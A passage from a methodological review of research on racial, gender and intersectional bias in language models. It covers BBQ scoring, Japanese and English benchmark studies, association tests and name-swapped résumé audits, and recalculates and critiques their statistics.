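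Each question is also paired with a non-negative one, in this case "Who was asking for directions?" A model that always chooses the Black man gives a stereotyped answer to the first question and a counter-stereotyped answer to the second. The two answers cancel out, so the score measures stereotyping rather than a tendency to name one group.

The bias score for disambiguated contexts is:

s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

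It runs from −1 (every such answer goes against the stereotype) to 1 (every one fits it), and Parrish and colleagues report it as a percentage. For ambiguous contexts they calculate s in the same way and multiply it by the error rate:

ambiguous score = (1 − accuracy) × s

Suppose a model answers 100 ambiguous questions, giving "unknown" 60 times, the stereotyped answer 30 times and the opposite answer 10 times. Then s = 2 × 30/40 − 1 = 0.5, and the ambiguous score is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. If a second model gives "unknown" 98 times and the stereotyped answer twice, its s is 1, the maximum, but its ambiguous score is 0.02, or 2%.

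The adjustment makes sense if the aim is to measure how often a model gives biased answers to these questions. But "unknown" works like a refusal that is scored as correct, so a model that nearly always chooses it will have a bias score close to zero, however biased its choices would be if it had to pick someone.

Deciding when "unknown" is correct also takes some judgement. Parrish and colleagues had crowdworkers check each template and rewrote any template that too few crowdworkers answered as intended. In one draft, an overweight person and a thin person talked about their diets. Many crowdworkers thought the answer to "Who fails at dieting?" was the overweight person, so the researchers added that both people had just started their diets.

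The early models tested chose "unknown" far too rarely, and none got more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions right. In the most biased model, UnifiedQA, about 77% of the errors fitted the stereotype. In one template about two students' rooms, UnifiedQA said the obese student's room was the sloppy one 80% of the time and never chose the other student's.

### Why BBQ's intersectional averages were close to zero

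Two parts of BBQ combine attributes, one pairing race with gender and the other pairing race with socioeconomic status. The person who fits the stereotype appears alongside someone who differs in race, in the other attribute, or in both. For a stereotype about Black men, the other person might be a white man, a Black woman or a white woman.

The average scores were close to zero, and Parrish and colleagues couldn't conclude that the models responded to more than one aspect of a person's identity. Yet the averages hid large scores for particular groups. The table gives UnifiedQA's scores in ambiguous contexts, as percentages:

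| Stereotyped group | Other person differs in gender | Differs in race | Differs in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian men | 34.3 | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| Middle Eastern women | 22.6 | 14.6 | 27.3 |
| Black women | −20.5 | 6.2 | −14.3 |
| White women | −35.8 | 7.1 | −27.2 |

The researchers suggest there may be measurable intersectional bias against Asian men and Middle Eastern women, whose scores are positive in all three columns. But separate racial and gender biases could also produce three positive scores. For Asian men, nearly all the bias appears when the other person is a woman. UnifiedQA seems to have applied these stereotypes to men rather than women, and the man's race made little difference.

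Testing for an interaction would require asking the same questions about a white man and a white woman to see whether the model chooses the man less often. BBQ's intersectional questions don't provide this comparison because they always include someone from the stereotyped group.

The score of −20.5 for Black women means that when a question was about a stereotype of Black women, the model tended to apply it to a Black man instead, not that the model favoured Black women in general. All of these figures come from just 25 race-and-gender templates, so one oddly worded template could have a large effect on a group's score.

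### The same attributes in different Japanese settings

In *Intersectional Bias in Japanese Large Language Models from a Contextualized Perspective*, Yanaka, He and colleagues (2025) adapted the BBQ format to study how bias depends on the social setting. Their dataset, inter-JBBQ, has eight templates about renting a home, finding a spouse, academic research and social etiquette in Japan. Each template describes two people, A and B, by up to six attributes, such as gender, nationality and salary. They tested GPT-4o and four versions of Swallow, a Japanese model.

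GPT-4o got 99.9% of the ambiguous questions right but only 57.9% of the disambiguated ones. On disambiguated questions about etiquette, its accuracy was 22.1%, below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests it often chose "unknown" for these as well.

That is sometimes reasonable. In one example, a person greets two colleagues, and one of them ignores the greeting. The added text says that A is known for being friendly, while B is introverted and doesn't usually return greetings. The dataset counts A as the correct answer to who returned the greeting that morning, but the text only makes A more likely. Low accuracy on questions like this may reflect caution more than bias.

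A prompt that warned against bias also affected how often models abstained. For the larger instruction-tuned Swallow model, the warning raised accuracy on ambiguous questions from 85.3% to 91.8% and lowered it on disambiguated ones from 86.8% to 75.5%, as would be expected if the model had become more likely to answer "unknown" to every question. GPT-4o's accuracy on disambiguated questions rose, so the warning didn't affect all models this way.

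The main claim is that the same combination of attributes can produce different bias in different settings. When a question asked who attracted more interest at a matchmaking event, the Swallow models mostly chose a woman over a transgender person, even with other attributes added. When another question asked who became an assistant professor in the humanities, some models switched between choosing a woman and a man as the attributes changed.

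This comparison doesn't establish the claim, though it is plausible. The first set of questions compares a woman with a transgender person, and the second compares a woman with a man, so the groups changed along with the setting. The woman was also always person A. In the matchmaking questions, the larger Swallow model without instruction tuning chose A in 12 of 13 cases, which could reflect a preference for women or for the letter A. The same model chose A in six of eight questions about science PhDs, where A was a man and B a transgender person.

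A fairer comparison uses only the science PhD questions in which, as in the matchmaking ones, A was a woman and B a transgender person. The same model chose A in seven of these 11 cases. The difference may be due to the setting, but there are far too few cases to rule out chance, and Yanaka and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few questions per combination for statistical analysis.

The answers were also unstable. Two of those 11 cases describe A only as female and B only as a transgender person, yet three of the four Swallow models gave different answers to the two. The researchers had set the models to answer deterministically, but they varied the order of the options and the wording of "unknown" between questions, which may explain the difference.

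### Six newer models on the English questions

Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 on BBQ's intersectional questions. They kept only the questions in which the two people differ in both attributes, so their results can't separate the effect of one attribute from that of the other.

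On ambiguous questions about race and gender, five of the models were right at least 99% of the time, and two of those gave no answers from which the researchers could compute a bias score. Llama 3 was right only 24% of the time, but its ambiguous score was 0.01. Dividing that by its error rate of 0.76 gives an s of about 0.013, so its unsupported answers were split almost evenly between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped choices. A near-zero score can therefore come from a model that hardly ever guesses, like the other models, or from one that guesses often but in no consistent direction, like Llama 3.

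Boufaied and colleagues report bias scores of 0.94 to 0.99 on disambiguated questions about race and gender for every model except Llama 3. They interpret these scores as a strong tendency towards stereotyped answers, but the scores are hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy of 84% to 93%.

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an accuracy of 90% and a bias score of 0.97. If the correct answer fitted the stereotype in half of the questions, as in the original BBQ, at least 40% of the model's answers would have to be correct and go against the stereotype. At most 60% could then fit the stereotype, so the score couldn't exceed 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2.

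The most likely explanation is that the analysis classed nearly all the questions as ones whose correct answer fits the stereotype. This would explain why each model's overall accuracy is almost identical to its accuracy on those questions. If so, a model could get a bias score near 1 just by reading the text correctly. The bias scores also match the models' accuracy on counter-stereotype questions to two decimal places in all six cases. Two separate measures would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so there may be an error in the calculations.

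The results for race and socioeconomic status are more convincing. All six models were 10 to 18 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer fitted the stereotype than when it didn't. An uneven mix of the two kinds of question can't explain the gap, because accuracy is calculated separately for each kind.

The study also includes a measure of fairness between subgroups:

SF = largest value of |overall rate − subgroup's rate| × subgroup's share of the data

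Here the rate is how often the model gives a favourable answer. The published values are all between 0.00 and 0.03, but the last term weights each subgroup's gap by its share of the data. A subgroup that makes up 5% of the data and has a rate 40 percentage points from the overall rate contributes only 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. With many small subgroups, this measure will be close to zero even when one of them fares very badly.

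Since these models pick their words partly at random, Boufaied and colleagues also asked each model 448 of the questions 20 times each. For five of the models, an average of 97% to nearly 100% of a model's answers to a question matched its most common answer. The average for Llama 3 was 73%. Gemma 3 was the most consistent model, at 99.7%, but only 87.8% of its answers were correct, so it must have repeated some mistakes.

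The researchers then counted the questions that received at least one wrong, stereotyped answer in 20 attempts. For Llama 3, this included every ambiguous question in the sample. But the count depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of giving a stereotyped answer each time has a 64% chance of giving at least one in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). A model that guesses as often as Llama 3 is almost certain to give at least one, even if it has no bias towards stereotypes. The share of all answers that were stereotyped, minus the share that were counter-stereotyped, would be more informative.

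### Association tests for models that pass explicit ones

If a model answers "unknown" to almost every ambiguous question, researchers need a task that doesn't offer that option. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which correctly answered 98% of BBQ's ambiguous questions by indicating that there wasn't enough information. They then gave it and seven other chat models a written version of the Implicit Association Test.

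The prompt contains a list of words and asks the model to write one of two names or group terms next to each. For example, the model might have to choose between "Julia" and "Ben" for words about home and work. The score is:

score = share of the first category's words matched with the stereotyped choice + the same share for the second category − 1

The score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, 0 if the choices are balanced and −1 if every choice goes against it. In one published response, GPT-4 matched all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black", which gives a score of 1. In another, it matched five of seven humanities subjects with "girl" and five of seven sciences with "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

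Overall, the eight models showed statistically significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The exceptions were the tests with Asian and Hispanic names.

A score of 1 shows a consistent association, but not necessarily a strong one. The model must choose one of the two options for every word, and if it always picks the more likely one, even a slight preference can produce a score of 1. The colour meanings of "black" and "white" may also contribute, but they can't explain a preference between "Julia" and "Ben".

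Bai and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions about people. In one test, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. GPT-4 was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. The models' decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups on average, though the bias was weaker than in the word lists.

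None of the models refused the word-list prompts, but they refused about 20% of the decision prompts. Refusals were most common for the stereotypes about guilt and weapons, and in Llama 2 Chat 7B and Claude 3 Opus. The published statistics imply 33,600 association scores and 26,529 decisions, about a fifth fewer, so the researchers apparently left out the refusals.

Leaving refusals out of the average gives a different result from counting them as neutral. Suppose a model's decisions fit the stereotype 70% of the time when it answers. If it refuses a fifth of all requests and those refusals count as neutral (50%), the figure across all requests is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. Leaving refusals out can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that refuses the most sensitive questions is scored only on the rest.

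### Comparing a model's associations with people's

Bai and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with people's results on the Implicit Association Test, because the scores come from word choices and the test uses reaction times. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs compared to humans*, tried to solve this problem by using the same kind of data for models and people.

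Their method uses free associations, the words that come up in response to a cue, such as "dog" in response to "cat". The researchers build networks from the responses of people and of several language models, linking each word to the words associated with it. They then simulate priming, in which reading one word makes related words easier to recognise. Activation starts at one word and spreads along the links, and the more of it that reaches another word, the stronger the association between the two.

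The calculation is the same for both kinds of network, so model and human scores are on the same scale. Abramski and colleagues applied it to gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party, and found that the models' biases resembled people's in some respects but not others.

For combined groups, the method would need to measure associations with whole phrases such as "black woman", because measuring "black" and "woman" separately could miss associations that appear only for the combination.

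### When reasoning lowers the score

Many newer models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes the results of Bai and colleagues' association test. They used 15 of the stereotypes and ran each one 50 times per model, with and without reasoning:

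| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

With reasoning, the scores fell by more than two thirds for GPT and Claude but hardly changed for Gemini and Llama. The researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model for Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For GPT, they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which are different models, so something other than reasoning could explain the gap. Llama 3.3 had no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step. The Claude result is therefore the best evidence that reasoning can lower the score.

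The effect also depended on the stereotype. It was largest for the association between race and guilt, then for the one between gender and careers. Scores for skin tone and weight barely changed, perhaps because words such as "dark" and "thin" often describe things other than people. Zhang and colleagues found similarly uneven effects when they asked models to reconsider their answers.

To see whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones, although people rate both as neutral. Reasoning made no significant difference, and the GPT and Claude scores rose slightly. Apsel and Jones suggest that models may draw on the values companies emphasise in training when they reason, and that these values cover racial stereotypes but not words like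 "restore". This fits the results, but the non-social test used only one set of words, compared with 15 social sets, so it was less likely to detect a small reduction.

A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the association is weaker. A model that recognises the exercise could divide the words evenly between Julia and Ben and score zero, then still suggest Ben for the management workshop. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models might just do better on this task, and propose examining the written reasoning to see where the answers change.

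These association tests measure one stereotype at a time, but they would be easy to adapt to combinations. A researcher could run the career and family words once with the names of Black men and women and once with the names of white men and women. Each run would give a gender score within one racial group, and the difference between the two scores would be the interaction between race and gender.

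## Identical résumés with different names

Economists were testing employers with identical résumés under different names long before anyone tested a language model this way. In a correspondence experiment, researchers apply for real jobs with fictitious applications that are equally strong but carry different names, then count the replies. In a 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan applied for jobs in Boston and Chicago, and applications with typically White names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, and applications with typically Black names again received fewer replies.

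The method is easier to use on a language model than on employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the applications in a field experiment usually differ slightly. With a model, the whole résumé can be the fixed context and the name can be the group term.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, told fourteen models to act as a hiring manager and decide, "yes" or "no", whether to give a candidate a phone interview. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real job postings, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically White name and the other a typically Black one.

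GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 pairs, which therefore say nothing about which name it favoured. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the White candidate 953 times (b) and only the Black candidate 443 times (c). The gap between the two callback rates is:

gap = (b − c) ÷ number of pairs = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could easily explain such an imbalance. If neither name had an advantage, the 1,396 pairs should split roughly evenly, with about 698 on each side. The test statistic is:

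χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level, so chance is not a credible explanation here.

For GPT-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, the two candidates got different answers in 2,803 pairs, about twice as many. But these split 1,382 to 1,421, which gives a χ² of only 0.5. Changing the name altered the outcome in almost 12% of pairs without clearly favouring either group. Reporting only the gap between the groups would hide this instability, which matters to the individual candidates.

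Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, found something similar in written text. They had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries under names from eight race-gender groups, and ran every prompt twice to measure how much the wording varied when the name stayed the same. The factual sentences stayed largely stable. The last sentence, which assessed the candidate's fit for the job, varied more with the name, especially in the three open models, but no group consistently fared better than the others.

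The p-values in Gao and colleagues' study mean more than those in the twelve-attribute test, because the job postings are a sample from a much larger database. The four pairs for one posting aren't independent of each other, so the researchers recalculated the uncertainty by resampling whole postings. This didn't change any of the main conclusions.

### A White advantage in 2023 and none afterwards

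GPT-3.5 was the only model to favour White names. Of the thirteen later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference (two of the nine would drop out after a Bonferroni correction). The pattern for gender was much the same: GPT-3.5 favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women. The table gives seven of the models, with gaps in percentage points:

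| Model | Release | Callback rate | White − Black | Male − female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | November 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
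| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

Gao and colleagues note that GPT-3.5's racial gap is larger than the 1.6 points they cite from the experiment by Kline and colleagues. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points from the same experiment, which would make GPT-3.5's gap about equal to the experiment's.

Comparing the callback gaps in percentage points is misleading. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of candidates, so White names received only about 2% more callbacks than Black names, compared with 50% more in Boston and Chicago. The gap looks more serious when measured in rejections, because GPT-3.5 rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White names.

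To measure gender gaps, Gao and colleagues created a Black male, a Black female, a White male and a White female candidate for every pair. These four candidates are enough to measure an interaction between race and gender, but they report only one gender gap per model, averaged over both races. The published results don't show whether Claude 3 Haiku's gap of 5.8 points in favour of women is 5.8 points for each race or, for example, 1 point among White candidates and 10.6 among Black candidates.

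### Black women highest, Black men lowest

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, do give separate results for the four groups. They generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with work experience, education and skills drawn at random from realistic distributions. They gave each résumé a random name typical of a race and gender, then had GPT-3.5 score the résumé from 0 to 100.

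These résumés differ in much more than the name, so they aren't matched pairs. Chance differences in quality largely average out over so many résumés, but the design needs far more data than a matched one to be equally precise.

The table shows average scores relative to White men, after adjusting for the content of the résumés:

| | Men | Women | Women − men |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White** | 0 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
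| **Black** | −0.303 | +0.379 | +0.682 |

The difference of differences is 0.682 − 0.223 = 0.459 points. If the separate effects had added up, Black women would have scored 0.08 points below White men, but they scored 0.379 points above.

This interaction is a new calculation from the published scores, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Each group's difference from White men has a p-value below 0.001, so the smallest difference, 0.223, is at least 3.29 standard errors from zero, and its standard error is at most 0.068. If the groups are about the same size and their scores vary equally, the standard error of the interaction is √2 times as large, or at most 0.096. The interaction is 0.459, nearly five times that.

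A Black name lowered the score by 0.303 among men and raised it by 0.156 among women, so the average effect of race was only −0.074. An audit of race alone would have found very little bias, even though Black men were at a clear disadvantage. Black women had the highest scores, which doesn't fit the idea that two disadvantages always compound.

Because GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, an average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that about one résumé in 16 loses five points and the rest lose nothing. If an employer hired everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would qualify. Compared with White men, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify, White women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely.

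### Searching for résumés instead of judging them

An employer with thousands of applications might first use a model to find the most relevant ones. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested this step in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using three models that turn a whole document into a single embedding. They calculated the cosine similarity between each job description and each résumé, selected the most similar 10%, and used a chi-square test to check whether each group made up an equal share of the selection. Every candidate had the surname Williams, and only the first name varied.

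Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests for each comparison. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men had the advantage in 51.9% and women in 11.1%. Wilson and Caliskan then compared pairs of combined groups:

| Comparison | First group favoured | Second group favoured |
|---|---|---|
| White men / White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
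| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% |

They conclude that the intersectional biases are more than the sum of the race and gender biases. The results point that way, since gender mattered much more among Black names than among White ones. But the table counts significant tests and doesn't measure the size of any advantage, so a slight preference in every occupation can give a higher percentage (100%) than a strong preference in only half of them (50%). Estimating the interaction would require subtracting the groups' actual selection rates.

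The gender results are also hard to reconcile. Women were favoured more often than men among both White and Black names, yet men were favoured far more often when the races were combined. If each group has the same number of names, a model that selects at least as many women as men within each race must also do so overall. The cutoff may explain some of the discrepancy, because the top 10% of a pool of four groups can differ from the top 10% of a pool of two.

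A larger problem is that the main result depends on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the proportions of White and Black people in the United States. When they used equally frequent names, the result reversed, with Black names favored in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

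Both choices are defensible. Proportional frequencies are closer to what real applicants would experience, since names typical of a minority are usually rarer. Equal frequencies are better for testing whether the racial association itself matters. The 85.1% figure therefore doesn't show that these models favour White names because they are White.

### What else a name signals

The frequencies are uncertain because some of the names have other meanings. "May", "Hope", "Virginia" and "Kenya" are all on the lists, and most of their occurrences in ordinary text probably aren't first names.

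Names also carry information about class, age and origin. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that a name signals education, income and citizenship as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* cites research showing that people perceived names as less strongly racial when those names were common among the children of highly educated mothers. A researcher who picks the most distinctively Black names may therefore also pick names that suggest a poorer background.

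A name can also suggest age, because names go in and out of fashion. To match the frequency of the Black names, Wilson and Caliskan used White names such as "Wilbert" and "Aileen", which may suggest an older candidate than "Stacy" does. "Abdul", one of their Black men's names, also suggests a religion.

Using many names per group reduces the influence of any one name, but it can't remove a signal that most of the group's names share. These experiments therefore measure the response to everything the names signal, not the effect of race alone. For an applicant named Latisha, that combined response may be the relevant quantity, because an employer's model would receive the same signals.

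### Separating the name from the description

Keita and colleagues turned 2,484 public résumés into twelve versions each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six racial or ethnic groups. They deliberately varied several identity signals at once (name, title, pronouns, affiliations and a few descriptive phrases) and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a suitable salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

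The male versions had a higher average salary in all ten combinations of model and role, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The gap also appeared in all six groups, but there could still be an interaction, because the gap could be twice as large in one group as in another. Keita and colleagues tested whether the recruiter's role changed the gender gap, and the same subtraction would show whether race did.

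The descriptive phrases are a more immediate problem, because they differed between the male and female résumés. A female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while a male version might describe a "technical" professional and "technical lead". The researchers chose these phrases because people often describe men and women this way. To find out how much the wording mattered, they took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of phrases with both a male and a female header (the line with the name, title and pronouns).

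This gives four versions and two separate effects. The header effect is the change in salary from a female to a male header with the same phrases. The wording effect is the change from female-coded to male-coded phrases under the same header. Averaged over the other factor, they add up to the full gap between the original male and female versions. These are the results for the ordinary recruiter:

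| Model | Header effect | Wording effect | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The header had no statistically significant effect in GPT-4o mini, so wording accounts for that model's entire gap. In the other three models, the header accounts for between a third and three fifths of the gap. For the senior expert, the header had a significant effect only in Llama, while male-coded wording raised the salary in all four models.

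Only the header effect is comparable with a name-swapping study, and even that includes the effect of titles and pronouns. The wording effect may have little to do with gender, since the male phrases included "senior manager" and "board committee chair". A recruiter could reasonably offer a board committee chair more money, whatever the person's name. So the finding that men had higher salary estimates in all ten cases is true of these applications but overstates the effect of a man's name.

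The racial comparisons are even less clear, because each group's versions ended with a different sentence about affiliations and, for some groups, languages. Differences between groups may come from that sentence. When the researchers asked four models to identify the group, the models labelled the White versions as White in only 8% of answers, and most of the other answers were that they couldn't tell.

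### How a six-point drop became a d of 6.9

*Fairness Is Not Enough* reports one of the largest effect sizes in this literature. In the audit, AI assistants rated three résumés from 1 to 100, under various names and with no name. For a human resources job, the fast version of Mistral's LeChat scored the same résumé an average of 6.3 points lower under White men's names than with no name. The effect size was d = 6.9, far above the 0.8 threshold for a large effect.

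The d of 6.9 is so large mostly because LeChat gave nearly the same score every time within each group. This version of d divides the difference between groups by the spread of scores within each group, so a difference of 6.3 points and a d of 6.9 imply a spread of about 0.9 points. If LeChat had given every White man's résumé exactly 85 and every nameless résumé exactly 91, the spread would have been zero and d infinite.

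The association tests on embeddings couldn't produce such a number, because they divide by the spread of all the scores together. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is:

d (all scores) = d (within groups) ÷ √(1 + d (within groups)² ÷ 4)

This turns 6.9 into 1.92. Both numbers are correct, but readers comparing effect sizes across studies need to know which one the researchers used.

Other results from the same audit show how little d can reveal about the number of points at stake:

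| Assistant and résumé | Group | Difference from nameless résumé | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat (fast), human resources | White men | −6.3 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek (fast), human resources | Black women | +1.0 | 1.3 |
| ChatGPT (slow), fraud | Black men | +9.3 | 1.0 |
| Copilot (fast), finance | White women | −0.3 | 0.8 |

By convention, Copilot's difference of a third of a point is a large effect, but the raw difference isn't always a better guide. If an assistant gives almost everyone 91, a six-point drop would put a candidate at the bottom of the list. The most useful figure would be the number of candidates who move across the employer's cutoff.

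Scores that barely vary can also make a model look fair. Grok 3 gave the finance and human resources résumés a 92 under every name, so it showed no bias on either. But for the human resources job, it also gave a 92 to a résumé written for a job in fraud prevention. A model that can't tell suitable candidates from unsuitable ones will often treat groups equally, but it is unfit for screening applicants.

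The race-by-gender interactions that the audit found in two versions of Gemini were both on the human resources résumé. The published averages show that, at least for Black and White names, they had opposite directions:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Women − men, Black names | −0.7 | +8.4 |
| Women − men, White names | +9.5 | +3.4 |
| Interaction | −10.2 | +5.0 |

Flash gave White men by far the lowest scores, while Pro gave Black men by far the lowest. Each group had only three names and nine scores, so neither result is strong evidence. Still, they suggest that we can infer little about one model from an interaction found in another, even if both come from the same company.

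### A direct test that found no interaction

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested directly whether race and gender interact, using stated group labels instead of names. They wrote 20 pairs of job advertisements. One version in each pair welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a coded form of exclusion. Six small open models played the role of a job seeker of a given race and gender and rated their interest in each job from 1 to 10.

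For each model and advertisement, the researchers subtracted the man's rating from the woman's within each race. They then used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares the ranks of scores across groups, to check whether these differences varied by race. They found no interaction between gender and race for either kind of advertisement (p = 0.62 and p = 0.21), and the average ratings of men and women of the same race never differed by more than 0.16 points.

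The result doesn't rule out interactions in hiring decisions, because the models were rating their own interest rather than assessing candidates. Gender had a clearer effect when the models acted as recruiters. Women scored an average of 0.82 points lower for advertisements with words such as "competitive" than for those with words such as "collaborative", while the difference for men was 0.26 points. The interaction test also didn't account for the same advertisements being used for every race, and this omission can make a real interaction harder to detect.

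When the models acted as recruiters, the coded advertisements removed an advantage that the inclusive ones had given Black candidates, but didn't put them behind White candidates. With the inclusive wording, the average score was 8.45 for Black candidates and 7.16 for White ones. With the coded wording, the averages were almost equal, at 6.25 and 6.16. Scores therefore fell by 2.20 points for Black candidates and 1.00 for White ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi call this difference, their main result on race, a penalty for non-White candidates.

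### Why the results conflict

It's tempting to explain the disagreements by the age of the models, but three of the studies tested GPT-3.5 and still reached different conclusions:

| Study | GPT-3.5's task | Gender result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | accept or reject for a phone interview | men accepted 1.92 points more often |
| An and colleagues | score from 0 to 100 | women scored 0.45 points higher |
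| Keita and colleagues | estimate a salary | male versions 1.0% to 1.4% higher |

OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3.5 over time, which may account for part of this. The names, résumés and prompts also differed. The type of output is another plausible cause. Keita and colleagues found that their models suggested higher salaries for the male versions but described the female ones in warmer terms, though the models mostly repeated the warm words from the applications. A model could similarly be more willing to interview women and still suggest lower pay for them.

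Some apparent differences in output are noise. When Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to recommend jobs for the same application twice, the top-five lists had an average overlap of 0.517, where 1 means identical. The overlap between male and female versions was 0.527. Without the repeated prompts, the difference between the male and female lists could have been mistaken for an effect of gender.

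Realistic detail may increase the bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, which found that simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Gao and colleagues, who gave their models only a posting's company, title, location and date, found gaps of at most 5.8 points. The kind of job may matter too. Gaebler and colleagues tested models on applications for teaching posts and found moderate differences by race and gender.

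Searching is also a different task from judging. Wilson and Caliskan's models only place documents closer together or further apart, and a rare name can shift a document's position for reasons unrelated to its quality. The models are never asked whether to hire someone, so they have no opportunity to apply a rule about fairness. Wilson and Caliskan's results and those of Gao and colleagues could therefore both be right for the models they tested.

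### How well post-training explains the reversal

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from post-training, in which a company trains a model further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. On this account, GPT-3.5 reproduced the advantage for White names found in its original training text. Post-training then pushed later models towards favouring minority candidates, and better methods eventually brought them closer to neutral.

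This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. Only one of the fourteen models dates from 2023, so comparing generations means comparing GPT-3.5 with everything else. OpenAI's models moved towards neutrality, with gaps going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14, but the group as a whole didn't. GLM-5.1, the newest model, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, while Llama 3.3 70B, a bigger model released four months later by the same company, had almost none.

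The researchers also point out that models with a larger gap in favour of White names tend to have a larger gap in favour of men, which would make sense if post-training affected both. In the published figures, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.31 for the thirteen models with both results. Without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07, so there is no sign that the gaps are correlated among the later models.

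The results of An and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training simply taught models to favour minority candidates, since Black men should then have benefited too. By Kitahara and Yamaguchi's account, the 2025 version of their study found lower scores for Black men in newer models as well, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports another explanation from An and colleagues, that efforts to remove bias may correct for gender while leaving stereotypes about particular combinations of race and gender in place. That would fit the interaction in their data, but it also hasn't been tested directly.

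Two of Wilson and Caliskan's three models came directly from a base model that had only learned to predict the next token, and the third came from one of those two. The models preferred White names, but the preference reversed when the names were equally common, so it doesn't clearly support the idea that the bias starts in the original training text. Comparing an open model before and after post-training would give better evidence. A researcher could give both versions the same matched résumés and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", since a base model may not follow the instruction to answer in one word. If the racial gap changed sign between the versions, post-training would be the likely cause. Using all four race-gender groups would show whether post-training also changed the interaction between race and gender.

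## How far the result depends on the wording of the context

A researcher who gives a model the same résumé under two names knows that the quality of the résumé can't explain a difference in the scores. The size of the difference may still depend on the résumé, though. One way to see this is to split the score for group a in context c into four parts:

score(c, a) = overall average + context effect + group effect + context-by-group effect

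Subtracting one group's score from another's in the same context cancels the first two parts. What remains is:

gap in context c = difference in group effects + difference in context-by-group effects

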